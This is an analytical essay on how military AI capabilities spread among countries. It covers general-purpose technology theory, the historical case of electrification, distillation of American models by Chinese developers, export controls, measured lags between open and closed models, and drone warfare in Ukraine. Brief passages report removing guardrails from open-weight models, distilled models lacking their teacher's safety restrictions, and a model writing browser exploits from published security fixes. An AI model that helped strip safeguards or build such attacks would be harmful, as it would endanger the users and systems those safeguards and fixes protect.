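Most theories about latecomers come from the study of particular weapons, such as battleships, carriers and stealth fighters. AI may spread differently because it is a technology with many uses rather than a single weapon. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz compares it with electricity and the internal combustion engine, which were used in many kinds of weapon and also changed civilian industry. Scholars disagree about which countries gain most from such technologies. "Developer" here means a country.

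Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, has many different uses, and delivers its full benefit only after people change other things to suit it. The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe (2021) explain in *Engines of Power* that the screw falls just short, because almost every industry uses screws but always to fasten things together. Electricity clearly meets all three criteria. Factories that simply replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor saved little energy. They gained much more later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor.

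### Horowitz's two scenarios

In Horowitz's first scenario, armed forces mostly use AI that is close to what companies sell to civilians. Software that recognises objects in photos can, with some changes, find vehicles in drone footage. Companies around the world have a reason to copy a profitable program, and many researchers publish their methods. Google released TensorFlow, its software for building AI, to the public in 2015. Horowitz thought that companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore might lead or follow closely behind. Being first would then bring little lasting military advantage. He expected competition to resemble the rivalry among many industrial countries over steel and chemicals in the late nineteenth century more than the two-country space race.

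If rivals had equally good AI, they might compete on numbers instead, for example by building large swarms of cheap drones. They would also differ in how well they used the AI, as Germany and France did with their tanks in 1940.

In the second scenario, the AI that matters most in war has no civilian equivalent. Horowitz's main example is software that coordinates a whole battle faster than human staff could. An army would have to develop it largely in secret, connect it to classified systems and protect it against hacking and jamming. Rivals would find it hard to copy, so early leaders would keep their advantage longer. Horowitz expected this to concentrate competition among the United States, China and Russia, though any of them could still fall behind if it failed to reorganise.

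The cost of computing could also favour early leaders. Training a complex model takes a lot of hardware, and if the cost rises beyond what most governments and companies can pay, only the richest will build the best models. But Horowitz also points out that a trained model needs far less computing power to run. Copying it may also cost almost nothing. A high training cost therefore limits how many countries can develop a model, but does not stop others from using one they buy, download or steal.

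In a later essay, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz expects both scenarios to happen at once. Most military uses will resemble commercial ones and give the first mover little advantage. Specialised uses will be rarer but could give it much more. He thinks American forces may have an edge in these, because decades of fighting have given them data that a large civilian population cannot supply. He adds that a rival can learn something just from seeing that a task is possible, even without knowing how the leader did it.

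Both pieces are about narrow AI, which does one kind of task, and the boundary Horowitz drew has since become less clear. OpenAI argued in a 2026 paper on international security that general models are taking over work that once needed specialised systems. OpenAI sells such models, so it has an interest in saying this. Horowitz expected armies to develop planning software in secret, but if a commercial model can do much of that planning, fewer uses belong in his second scenario. An army's private data and links to its own weapons would still be hard to copy.

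### Do general-purpose technologies make countries more equal?

Drezner (2019), in *Technological change and international relations*, expects general-purpose technologies to spread from leading countries to lagging ones faster than "prestige" technologies such as space programmes, and to narrow the gap between those countries. This is because private companies lead the development of general-purpose technologies and the fixed costs are lower, whereas governments lead prestige projects, which cost a great deal before they produce anything.

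Some recent writing on drones supports him. Scharre (2026) argues that affordable drones and AI are helping smaller states and armed groups threaten American forces, and that the United States will not have the kind of lead it once had in stealth. Horowitz said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz* that a country's attack drones can change how wars are fought without being as good as American Tomahawk missiles.

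However, the most capable AI models fit Drezner's categories badly. Private companies lead their development, as he would expect of a general-purpose technology, but training them has the high fixed cost of a prestige technology. His argument applies better to countries that use AI than to countries that want to build their own models.

### Why a strong civilian industry may matter more

A country can buy an electric generator without electrifying its army. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) argues that Drezner and Horowitz make too little of the difference between the two. It calls the larger change, electrifying the army, a general-purpose military transformation.

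Such a transformation is broad because the technology improves many parts of an armed force, and slow because each use requires further inventions, trained people and new ways of working. It is also partly indirect. For example, electricity helped armies by making factories more productive, even when the weapons those factories made had no electrical parts.

Ding and Dafoe conclude that a general-purpose technology favours armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in it. Such a technology has far more civilian uses than military ones, so civilian companies employ most of the skilled people and set most of the technical standards. Horowitz's adoption capacity theory is about whether a force has the money and flexibility for one particular innovation, but a weak electrical industry, for example, makes every electrical innovation harder to adopt.

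A country's supply of specialists matters more for a technology with many military uses than for one with few. Suppose each use needs 300 specialists, and one country can spare 1,000 while its rival can spare 15,000. If the technology has only one use, both countries have enough specialists, and the first may do just as well. If it has 40 uses, taking full advantage of it requires 12,000 specialists. The rival can then staff all 40 uses, but the first country can staff only three, even if both can buy the same machines.

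Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, offer another way to see the disagreement with Drezner. They suggest judging how much attention a government should give to a technology by this formula:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation

Importance is how useful the technology is to the economy or the armed forces. An externality is an effect on people who neither buy nor sell it, such as the benefit a factory gets from engineers whom another company trained. Nationalisation here means how far that effect helps one country relative to its rivals. Nobody can measure the three terms precisely, so the formula is a way to organise an argument. Drezner in effect expects most of the benefits of a general-purpose technology to cross borders, while Ding and Dafoe expect many of them to stay where the engineers, companies and power stations are.

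### How Britain and Russia electrified their armed forces

Militaries used electricity for searchlights that protected harbours at night, and for telephones and radio that carried orders. On battleships, electrical instruments helped one officer to aim and fire many guns together, which was part of what made *Dreadnought* and its successors effective at long range. These uses were less dramatic than the war-winning weapon that many people in the late nineteenth century had expected electricity to produce. In 1911, one magazine predicted that by 1950 invisible currents would blow up ammunition from a distance.

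These uses took a long time to spread. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. The British fleet had radio by 1900, but its worldwide network was still patchy in 1914. The German air force did not have a full set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to adopt it fully, partly because senior officers disliked the idea of taking orders from shore.

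Civilian industry was also slow to adopt electricity. Ding and Dafoe report that electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the power in American factories in 1899 and 55 percent in 1919. The large productivity gains came in the 1920s, about four decades after inventors produced practical dynamos and light bulbs.

Armed forces came to depend on this civilian industry. Before the First World War, a US Army electrician-sergeant earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. American coastal forts used direct current while civilian companies were switching to alternating current. The army found it expensive to maintain separate systems and eventually adopted alternating current too.

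Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia to test whether the strength of a country's electrical industry made a difference. They calculate that Russia took until 1930 to match the amount of electricity Britain produced per person in 1910. Russia had no leading electrical companies of its own and imported important parts, such as high-voltage transformers. When the First World War cut off those imports, Russian industry could not replace them.

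Output per person is a reasonable guide to how many people worked with electricity, but it understates what a large country can produce. Russia had more than three times as many people as Britain, so it could have matched Britain's total output with less than a third of Britain's output per person.

The Russian armed forces had tried hard to electrify, training scientists, subsidising companies and testing new equipment. Russian electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and in 1877 Japan sent a delegation to learn from the navy's mine school. Alexander Popov, who taught at the navy's torpedo school, demonstrated a radio receiver in 1895. In 1904, during the Russo-Japanese War, Russian forces jammed Japanese warships' radio signals, the first known use of electronic warfare. Although Russia had helped to invent military radio and was one of the first countries to use it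 in battle, it could not supply its own forces, and its navy fought the war with German radio equipment.

The Russian army did worse. At Tannenberg in August 1914, German forces captured about 100,000 Russian soldiers. One of the two Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Russians also lacked people who could encrypt radio messages properly, so the Germans listened to their marching orders. Ding and Dafoe cite an American signals officer and a military historian who blamed the defeat largely on poor communications. Poor electrical equipment clearly hurt Russia, but it did not decide every battle. In the weeks after Tannenberg, the Russians badly defeated Austria-Hungary in Galicia, even though engineers in Budapest had built some of the first practical transformers.

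The evidence for the indirect effect is suggestive. Britain had 154 military aircraft when war began in 1914, and by the end its factories were making about 30,000 a year. Over the whole of the Second World War, American factories made more than 250,000. Electricity helped make production on this scale possible. But the United States also had more people and raw materials than its enemies, and nobody was bombing its factories, so we can't tell from the totals how much was due to electricity.

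If Ding and Dafoe are right, the country that gains most may be the one with the widest industrial base, rather than the inventor or the quickest buyer. Such a country has enough companies, infrastructure and skilled workers to use the technology almost everywhere. This would preserve the existing military balance if the country with the strongest armed forces also had the strongest industry, but a rising power with stronger industry could overtake it.

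### Submarines as a control

Russia's failure to electrify might have had little to do with its electrical industry. Russia was poorer than Britain overall, and its officers might have resisted new technology. Ding and Dafoe test these explanations against submarines, which arrived in the same period and also changed naval warfare but had few uses. If general poverty or conservative officers were the problem, Russia should have been just as far behind in submarines.

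Like the first country in the invented example, Russia could evidently find enough skilled people for one demanding technology, the submarine. In 1912 it launched the *Krab*, the first submarine designed to lay mines. It entered the First World War with 18 diesel-electric submarines, and its best types were as good as foreign ones. In the Baltic, Russia's *Bars* class sank eight merchant vessels in 1916 and 1917, while British submarines sank 15 in total. Russian submarines sank or captured another 25 ships in the Black Sea.

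The comparison is useful but imperfect. Sinkings depend on how many targets pass by, and the numbers are small. Submarines also ran on electric motors and batteries when submerged, and Russia had relied on Germany for its best submarine engines. Ding and Dafoe reasonably see this dependence as another sign of Russia's electrical weakness, but it also means their control case was partly electrical.

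Their claim that electricity spread more slowly than submarines is weaker, because it depends on the starting dates. They date the modern submarine from the American *Holland* of 1900 and note that all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets by 1913, 13 years later. They start radio with Hertz's demonstration in 1888, 26 years before the Royal Navy's network of 1914. But the British inventor George Garrett built a submarine, the *Resurgam*, in 1879, and counting from then gives 34 years for submarines. Counting radio from the first sets in the British fleet gives 14 years, almost the same as the 13 years for submarines.

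Ding and Dafoe acknowledge the limits of relying on one case. Their choice of countries also leaves out an awkward comparison with Germany, which had a larger electrical industry than Britain in 1914. They cite Britain's success in intercepting and reading German messages as evidence of its electrical strength, but Britain owed part of that success to a codebook that the Russian navy had recovered from a wrecked German cruiser and shared with the British. Britain had also cut Germany's undersea telegraph cables, which pushed more German messages onto radio. In 1940 Britain again did better than Germany, this time with radar, although Germany had the better sets.

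Industrial strength therefore seems to help explain why Britain did better than Russia, but not why Britain sometimes did better than Germany. A country may need a strong industry to compete at all, but among countries that have one, organisation may matter more.

### Has AI followed electricity's timetable?

Ding and Dafoe used electricity's history to estimate when AI would transform armed forces. The current wave of AI began in the early 2010s with advances in deep learning, a method of training large neural networks, so a delay of about 40 years, like electricity's, would put the transformation around the 2050s. They thought scholars who expected major effects within 10 to 20 years greatly overestimated the speed of adoption, though they mentioned evidence that newer general-purpose technologies produce benefits sooner. The journal accepted their article on 2 December 2022, two days after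 OpenAI released ChatGPT.

AI has since improved and spread much faster than this timetable suggested. More than 100,000 American personnel have used Maven. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* reports that US forces used Claude, a commercial model made by Anthropic, to support operations in Iran. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, says rivals can now reproduce an AI breakthrough within months or even weeks.

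Counting users can be misleading, though. In the 1880s, less than 20 years after the first practical dynamos, large warships already carried three of them. Each supplied 200 amps at 80 volts, so together they produced:

3 × 200 × 80 = 48,000 watts, or 48 kilowatts

Today's figures for military AI could make adoption look more complete than it is. Someone who counted ships with dynamos in 1885 might have thought that the navy had already electrified, when most of the change was still to come. After the Second World War, a single generator on a large warship could produce 1,000 kilowatts.

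Even so, major military effects now look likely to take far less than 40 years, partly because AI can use existing infrastructure. Electricity needed new power stations and wires, while AI can reach an office through computers and networks installed for other purposes. It still needs new data centres, but an army does not have to build one at every base.

AI also needs fewer complementary inventions than electricity did. An engineer had to fit a motor to each kind of machine, whereas one general model can translate a document, summarise intelligence reports and write software from instructions in ordinary language. This weakens the main reason Ding and Dafoe gave for slow adoption, and also their claim that a country needs many AI engineers to adapt general models to military tasks, because the models can do some of that work. In the invented example, if each use needed 20 specialists instead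 of 300, all 40 uses would need 800, and the country with 1,000 specialists could match its rival.

International rivalry may be speeding up adoption too. *Technological Change and the International System*, which covers two centuries of data, concludes that countries adopt technology faster when power is less concentrated. But several great powers were also competing before 1914, so rivalry probably does not explain why AI has spread faster than electricity.

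In the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding still predicted a "diffusion marathon" in which AI would spread through the economy over decades. This timeline partly reflects his focus on the whole economy. He told Wang in the interview *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (2025) that the leaders of past industrial revolutions were the countries that spread new technologies throughout their economies. But an armed force could gain from a few uses of AI long before AI has changed most workplaces.

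The theory's claims about organisation have held up better than its timetable. Armed forces already use AI for many different tasks, depend heavily on civilian companies for it, and still have to change how they work. Horowitz told ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare* that he worried American companies would lead in AI while the US government adopted it slowly because of its bureaucracy and budget process. China might then develop the same capability later but benefit from it sooner. The US Navy had a similar problem with radio, because buying the equipment was easier than changing who gave the orders.

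Ding and Dafoe also argued that nobody could yet foresee AI's military effects, and that any firm prediction deserved deep scepticism. That scepticism turned out to be warranted for their own estimate of the 2050s.

### What is the industrial base for AI?

AI has no obvious equivalent to electricity output per person, which was a workable measure of a country's industrial base. The National Institute for Public Policy treats AI competition as a contest over industrial inputs, and judges that China is behind in advanced models and the hardware to run them. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, lists talent and data alongside computing power. Ding puts more weight on how widely people use the technology. According to the Economic Innovation Group, he thinks the United States has big advantages over China both in general-purpose technologies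 and in spreading them.

Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* argues that military recruits would need less training if more Americans already knew how to use AI. It also cites figures showing that 17 percent of Americans expect AI to have a positive effect on their country over the next 20 years, while as many as 83 percent of people in China are optimistic about it. These figures measure optimism rather than skill, but people who distrust a technology may be slower to learn it.

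*The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race (2026)* argues instead that power could shift quickly towards China and other innovative countries as they combine AI with drones and robots. To build these weapons, a country needs factories as well as good AI models. China makes far more drones than the United States, and per-person measures understate how much it can produce because its population is so large.

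Britain was ahead of Russia on nearly every measure of electrical industry, so Ding and Dafoe did not have to decide which measure mattered most. The United States and China each lead on some measures of AI industry, so the theory does not clearly predict an advantage for either. Which measures matter most probably depends on how AI is used. Chips, data centres and software companies matter most for planning and cyber operations, but a country that loses thousands of drones a week in a war must also be able to replace them.

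A country with a narrow industrial base may still do well if a war depends on the few uses it has mastered, as Azerbaijan did with imported drones in 2020.

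## How quickly do AI capabilities reach armed forces that did not build them?

An armed force that wants advanced AI has more options than Azerbaijan had with drones, which it needed Turkey and Israel to sell it. It can work from published research, download a model, pay for access to one, train its own model on a better model's answers, steal a model, or buy the chips to build one. Most of these routes take months, but getting enough chips can take years. "Developer" here means the country whose companies built a model, which for the most capable models has so far been the United States.

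### Published research and open-weight models

Physicists have known for decades how a nuclear weapon works, but only nine countries have built one, because the materials are hard to get. Captain Kyle Dotterrer of the US Army argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that AI's central ideas are just as public, and that the hardware is much easier to buy than enriched uranium. Researchers posted about 12,500 AI papers on the main open server in 2021 and nearly 45,000 in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek built R1, the model that made it famous in January 2025, by recombining techniques from Western research.

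This route may be narrowing. Chan (2026) told a congressional committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that American companies now share fewer of their newest findings. Chinese companies, however, publish detailed technical reports with many of their models.

They also publish the models themselves. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model. An army that does so can adapt the model and keep it inside a closed network, and the company that made it cannot switch it off. Users can also remove the model's guardrails, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out. According to Chan, Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. A third country's army may therefore get its AI from China even though the United States has the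 better models.

For drones and forward bases, the model also has to run on small machines. *Open-weight models*, by the research institute Epoch AI, found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year.

### Commercial access

The simplest way for armed forces to get AI they did not build is to pay a company for it, as the Pentagon does for Gemini. Rival armed forces can't do this openly. Anthropic, for example, does not sell access to its Claude models in China. But Chinese companies get around such rules through "transfer stations", resellers that pass requests on and hide where they came from, according to a 2026 advisory from the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI. The companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams.

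The main drawback of outside models for an army is that it has to send its data to someone else's servers. Researchers in Unit 96941, a Chinese military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, considered such models unsuitable for classified information. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the project.

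### What distillation passes on

Unit 96941 was using distillation, which means training one AI model (the "student") on the outputs of a stronger one (the "teacher"). Developers write a large set of questions, collect the teacher's answers and discard the poor ones. They then train the student to give similar answers. The teacher's owner does not have to hand over the model or explain how it works.

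In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), another Reuters report, explains that training on another model's answers appeals to developers who are short of chips because they pay for an expensive answer once and can reuse it many times.

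A student model learns more if the teacher model's output includes the steps leading to an answer. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, thinks Chinese military researchers are trying to copy this reasoning, which costs far more to develop than a set of correct answers.

Distillation can look cheaper than it is. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) cites a 2023 Stanford project that cost $600, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's Llama model. But the $600 covered only the last step, because the Stanford team started with Llama, which Meta had already trained, and used an OpenAI model as the teacher.

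A student model does not acquire everything from its teacher. It learns from the teacher's answers to the questions its developers asked, so thousands of answers about programming will teach it little about finding submarines. It may also lack the teacher's safety restrictions, which an army might consider an advantage. Its owner still needs chips to train and run it. Trevor Koverko, who co-founded an AI data company, describes the result as "selected capabilities" in a cheaper system under local control, according to *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026). He does not think it makes anyone independent of the leading models.

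The Shanghai researchers similarly warned that developers who rely too much on distillation could end up waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Distillation can shorten a lag, but a country needs its own research to take the lead.

### Is the Chinese military using American models?

Reuters published its review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents at the end of July 2026. Cheung had analysed over 60 of the papers, and Reuters found about two dozen more military cases. Together they show that distillation is common in Chinese military research.

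The examples Reuters reports are weaker evidence that American models have made Chinese forces stronger. Two of the most obviously military ones involve drones that analyse video when their communications are cut, and target recognition in a simulated naval operation. In both, researchers used distillation to fit a model onto small hardware, but Reuters does not say that the model they distilled was American. The American models it names in military-linked projects are old or small. Unit 96941's paper used GPT-3.5 and appeared in 2025, when that model was already well behind the best. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, to create training data for monitoring social media.

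The Chinese military may be keeping its best work secret. The public papers describe experiments, not weapons in service, and we cannot judge from them how well any unit would fight with the resulting technology.

Chinese military researchers have also begun to worry about others distilling their models. In January 2026, researchers at the Army Engineering University proposed ways to hide the logic that a model's answers reveal. American agencies now advise companies to use a similar defence by subtly altering the answers they give to suspected distillers.

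### How much of China's progress comes from distillation?

In their September 2026 advisory, the three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, of collecting billions of tokens (pieces of text) from American models since at least late 2024. They called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work and said it greatly reduced the time and money needed to train an advanced model.

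Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, according to Epoch AI's records. DeepSeek could not have used those two models to train the original R1, which came out in January 2025. It released new versions of V3 until at least December 2025, so for V3 the agencies may only have the dates wrong.

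The agencies also say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, and by late July Moonshot was denying that it had built Kimi K3 by distillation. If the agencies are right, Moonshot took the data and trained on it in less than two months. That was probably enough time to improve a model it was already training, but not to build one from scratch.

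Anthropic made a more specific accusation against Alibaba, saying that operators linked to the company used nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 28.8 million messages with Claude between 22 April and 5 June 2026. That averages about 26 per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might make, which helps to explain why such campaigns are hard to spot.

When American officials raised distillation in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments. The American agencies themselves call distillation legitimate and useful. The dispute is about whether Chinese companies broke the terms of use to get the answers they used for it.

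A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason China has narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chan also thinks distillation cannot fully explain China's progress, because American researchers recognise some published Chinese methods as genuine innovations. Public evidence suggests that distillation has helped a good deal, but it isn't enough to determine how far behind Chinese models would be without it.

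An armed force that stole the model itself would get everything that distillation leaves out. Meta's first Llama model leaked in March 2023, and within weeks volunteers had made versions that followed instructions better, handled images or ran on weaker computers. But a thief would get only one generation of the technology and would still need chips to run it.

### How far behind are open-weight and Chinese models?

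Most researchers measure the gap between open-weight and closed models by taking an open-weight model's score on a set of tests, finding the first closed model to reach that score, and counting the time between the two. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months. In May 2026, it put the lag at four months for the period since January.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate of the lag. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The same model can therefore be described as two or three months behind, depending on the date of measurement. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

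Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compares the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. The best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones could. The length for closed models was doubling every 5.5 months, so:

lag = 5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but its result is close to Epoch AI's. Its figures also imply that open models were improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but that seems doubtful because Epoch AI's second estimate of the average lag was slightly longer than its first.

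At the same rate of progress, a seven-month lag means that the leader's models can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as the follower's can, so even a short lag can be a large difference in ability.

Open models do worse on some other tests. *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber skills as of October 2026. In August, Semafor reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated a lag of four to seven months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a test they can see, so the private figure may be the better guide to performance on unfamiliar military problems.

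| Comparison | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight and closed models (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Best Chinese and American models (Epoch AI) | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Raschka) | November and December 2026 | 2 months at release, 3 months on 3 December |
| Amazon Ergo (Raschka) | December 2026 | 6 months |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
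| Cyber skills (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Private tests (*How far behind are open models*) | Undated | 8 to 10 months |

Two models with the same score may not be equally useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that almost nobody did valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, despite the excitement about it. They think more recent open models, such as Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, can do many of the coding jobs behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. If so, open models' practical usefulness has grown more than the fairly steady lag suggests.

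All these measures cover only released models, and Raschka notes that a company may have reached a given score privately before its public model did. The developer's real lead could therefore be longer than any figure in the table, but its armed forces benefit from the extra time only if the company gives them early access.

### Why running a model is harder than having one

Every copy of a model needs chips to run on. In a hypothetical example, two armed forces have the same model, and each chip can run ten AI agents at once. The first has 100,000 chips and can run a million agents, while the second has 5,000 and can run 50,000. They are equal if each only wants advice on a plan, but the first has a large advantage if they want to read every intercepted message or search thousands of programs for weaknesses.

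The United States has far more of this capacity. Chan reports that four American companies planned to invest $650 billion in 2026, or about $160 billion each. Alibaba planned to invest a little over $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. The American investment is mostly for civilian customers, though, and the armed forces have to compete with them for capacity. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for capacity to run models is growing much faster than supply.

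Chinese companies have responded by making their models more efficient. Many use a design in which only part of the model processes each piece of text. In the example, halving the computing power each agent needs would let the second force run 100,000 agents, still only a tenth as many as the first. The first force could also copy the method if the second's companies published it.

Large data centres help less when a weapon has to work without a connection to them. Dotterrer notes that ships, aircraft and forward bases may lose contact with distant servers, so they need models that run on the hardware they carry. A drone that recognises vehicles uses one small chip, but training the next generation of leading models depends heavily on large data centres. This is why many American officials see chips as the best way to keep China behind.

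### Do export controls help the developer?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. With its allies, it also keeps China from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print tiny circuits. Chinese factories have to print the same layer several times on older machines, so they produce more defective chips and each working chip costs more. The Soviet Union was similarly limited in making submarine propellers until it bought better milling machines.

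Chan thinks the controls have slowed China's AI development in the near term. The case for the controls is strongest for capabilities that need a lot of computing power, because distillation and published research do not supply chips.

But the controls have gaps. Chan says Chinese companies have probably kept close to the leaders partly by smuggling chips and using computers overseas. The White House also loosened the controls in December 2025, letting Nvidia, the leading AI chip company, sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Dotterrer notes that 18 of the world's 20 largest AI chip clusters then relied mainly on chips of that generation. On 16 November 2026 the US government announced tighter limits, including a rule on remote access to chips, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

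Chan's main objection is that the controls may speed up China's chip development in the long run. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market. In 2025, Chinese chips made up nearly 41 percent, and Huawei accounted for about half of those. Huawei was expected to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and another Chinese company, Cambricon, planned to deliver 500,000. These chips are much less powerful than Nvidia's best, so Huawei links large numbers of its own together. These systems use more electricity, but China can build power stations quickly and added more than 540 gigawatts of capacity in 2025.

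Chan is probably right about the direction of the effect, but its size is uncertain. Controls on Nvidia raise Chinese companies' share of the market even if those companies don't make any more chips. China had announced in 2014 that it wanted to lead the main parts of the chip industry by 2030, so it would have spent heavily even without the controls. The controls gave China a stronger reason to hurry and gave its chipmakers customers who could no longer rely on buying from Nvidia.

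Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on when the United States needs the advantage. Slowing China for a few years is valuable if a war or crisis comes in that time, but otherwise the United States may face a Chinese chip industry that it can no longer restrict.

### Attackers using other people's AI

Cyberattackers can also use AI they did not build. The makers of the Firefox browser publish security fixes in its code before users receive the update. In an experiment that Epoch AI published in October 2026, the AI model GLM 5.3 used these fixes to work out the flaws and write attacks that needed only one click from the victim. It did this for six releases of Firefox, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each, even though it was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills.

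A small group of criminals could start using such a model the day it appears, without changing doctrine or waiting for an official to approve the purchase. Armed forces are much slower, so the lag in the models is only part of their delay.

### What the lags mean for the timing model

If both sides learn equally fast, the timing model reduces to the diffusion lag minus any wait before the developer's own armed forces receive the AI model. The table compares a wait of one month, roughly the Pentagon's current target, with the 18 months the Pentagon waited for GPT-4. It assumes that a rival can start using an equivalent AI model as soon as one appears.

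| Measured lag | Sole effective use if the developer's forces wait 1 month | If they wait 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro at release) | 1 month | −16 months |
| 4 months (open-weight average) | 3 months | −14 months |
| 7 months (Chinese average) | 6 months | −11 months |
| 10 months (top of the range on private tests) | 9 months | −8 months |

With an 18-month wait, the rival uses the technology well first at every measured lag.

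The rival may also be slow to put a model to use. Dotterrer argues that China has organised its institutions to turn civilian technology into military equipment quickly. Yet some Chinese military researchers were still writing about GPT-3.5 in 2025. If a rival takes six months longer than the developer to learn to use a model, every figure in the table rises by six months. Nobody has published reliable absorption times for either country's armed forces, so we cannot use the table to predict which would be first.

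For uses that need many chips, a rival's lag is the time it needs to get an equivalent model or the time it needs to get enough hardware, whichever is longer. If the model takes four months and the hardware takes 36, the lag is 36 months. If both countries take equally long to learn to use the model well, and the developer waits one month before it starts learning, the developer would be the only country able to use the model well on that scale for 35 months.

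## Who has gained most from AI in recent wars, and what held others back?

Armed forces' use of AI in recent wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran gives some direct evidence of how well they can absorb it. Much of what people call AI warfare involves cheap drones with little or no AI, so the evidence is easy to misread. Guidance systems and commercial parts have become so cheap that almost any country can make large numbers of accurate weapons, a wider change that Horowitz calls "precise mass". He told the Council on Foreign Relations that "you don't need ChatGPT to launch precision weapons". "Developer" here means a country, so the United States counts as the developer of American companies' models.

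### Ukraine

Ukraine built more than four million drones in 2025 and planned to build seven million in 2026, according to Shugart (2026), in *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military*. In August 2025, Foreign Affairs (2025) attributed 80 percent of Russian casualties and 90 percent of destroyed Russian tanks and armoured vehicles to Ukrainian drones. Most drones on both sides are first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers using live video from the drone's camera. Steckler (2026), a former US Army aviation officer who interviewed Ukrainian soldiers, American officials and drone builders, found in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that the vast majority are far from autonomous.

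These drones use AI mainly for terminal guidance and for navigation without GPS, which Russia and Ukraine both jam. In terminal guidance, the pilot selects a target, and if jamming then cuts the radio link, the drone flies the last few hundred metres by itself. To navigate without GPS, a long-range drone compares its camera view with stored satellite images to work out where it is. Ukraine makes drones that can fly up to 600 miles this way, according to Scharre. The method works less well in poor visibility, and also when drones fly low, because nobody has comparable reference images taken from near the ground.

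Terminal guidance is cheap. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law supplies a module for about $300 per drone. Steckler cites a 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Suppose that a drone costs $500 without the module, and take the middle of each range:

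without AI: $500 ÷ 0.15 ≈ $3,300 for each drone that arrives

with AI: ($500 + $300) ÷ 0.75 ≈ $1,070 for each drone that arrives

The saving in pilots' time is even larger, since the same number of flights produces five times as many arrivals. But not every arrival is a hit, and Steckler notes that these strikes are still imprecise.

AI could therefore matter more than one would expect from the number of AI-equipped drones. If only one drone in ten had the module, those drones would make up about 36 percent of all arrivals (7.5 out of 21 for every 100 drones launched). The real share is uncertain. Many Ukrainian units avoid jamming more simply, with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot and need no AI to get through.

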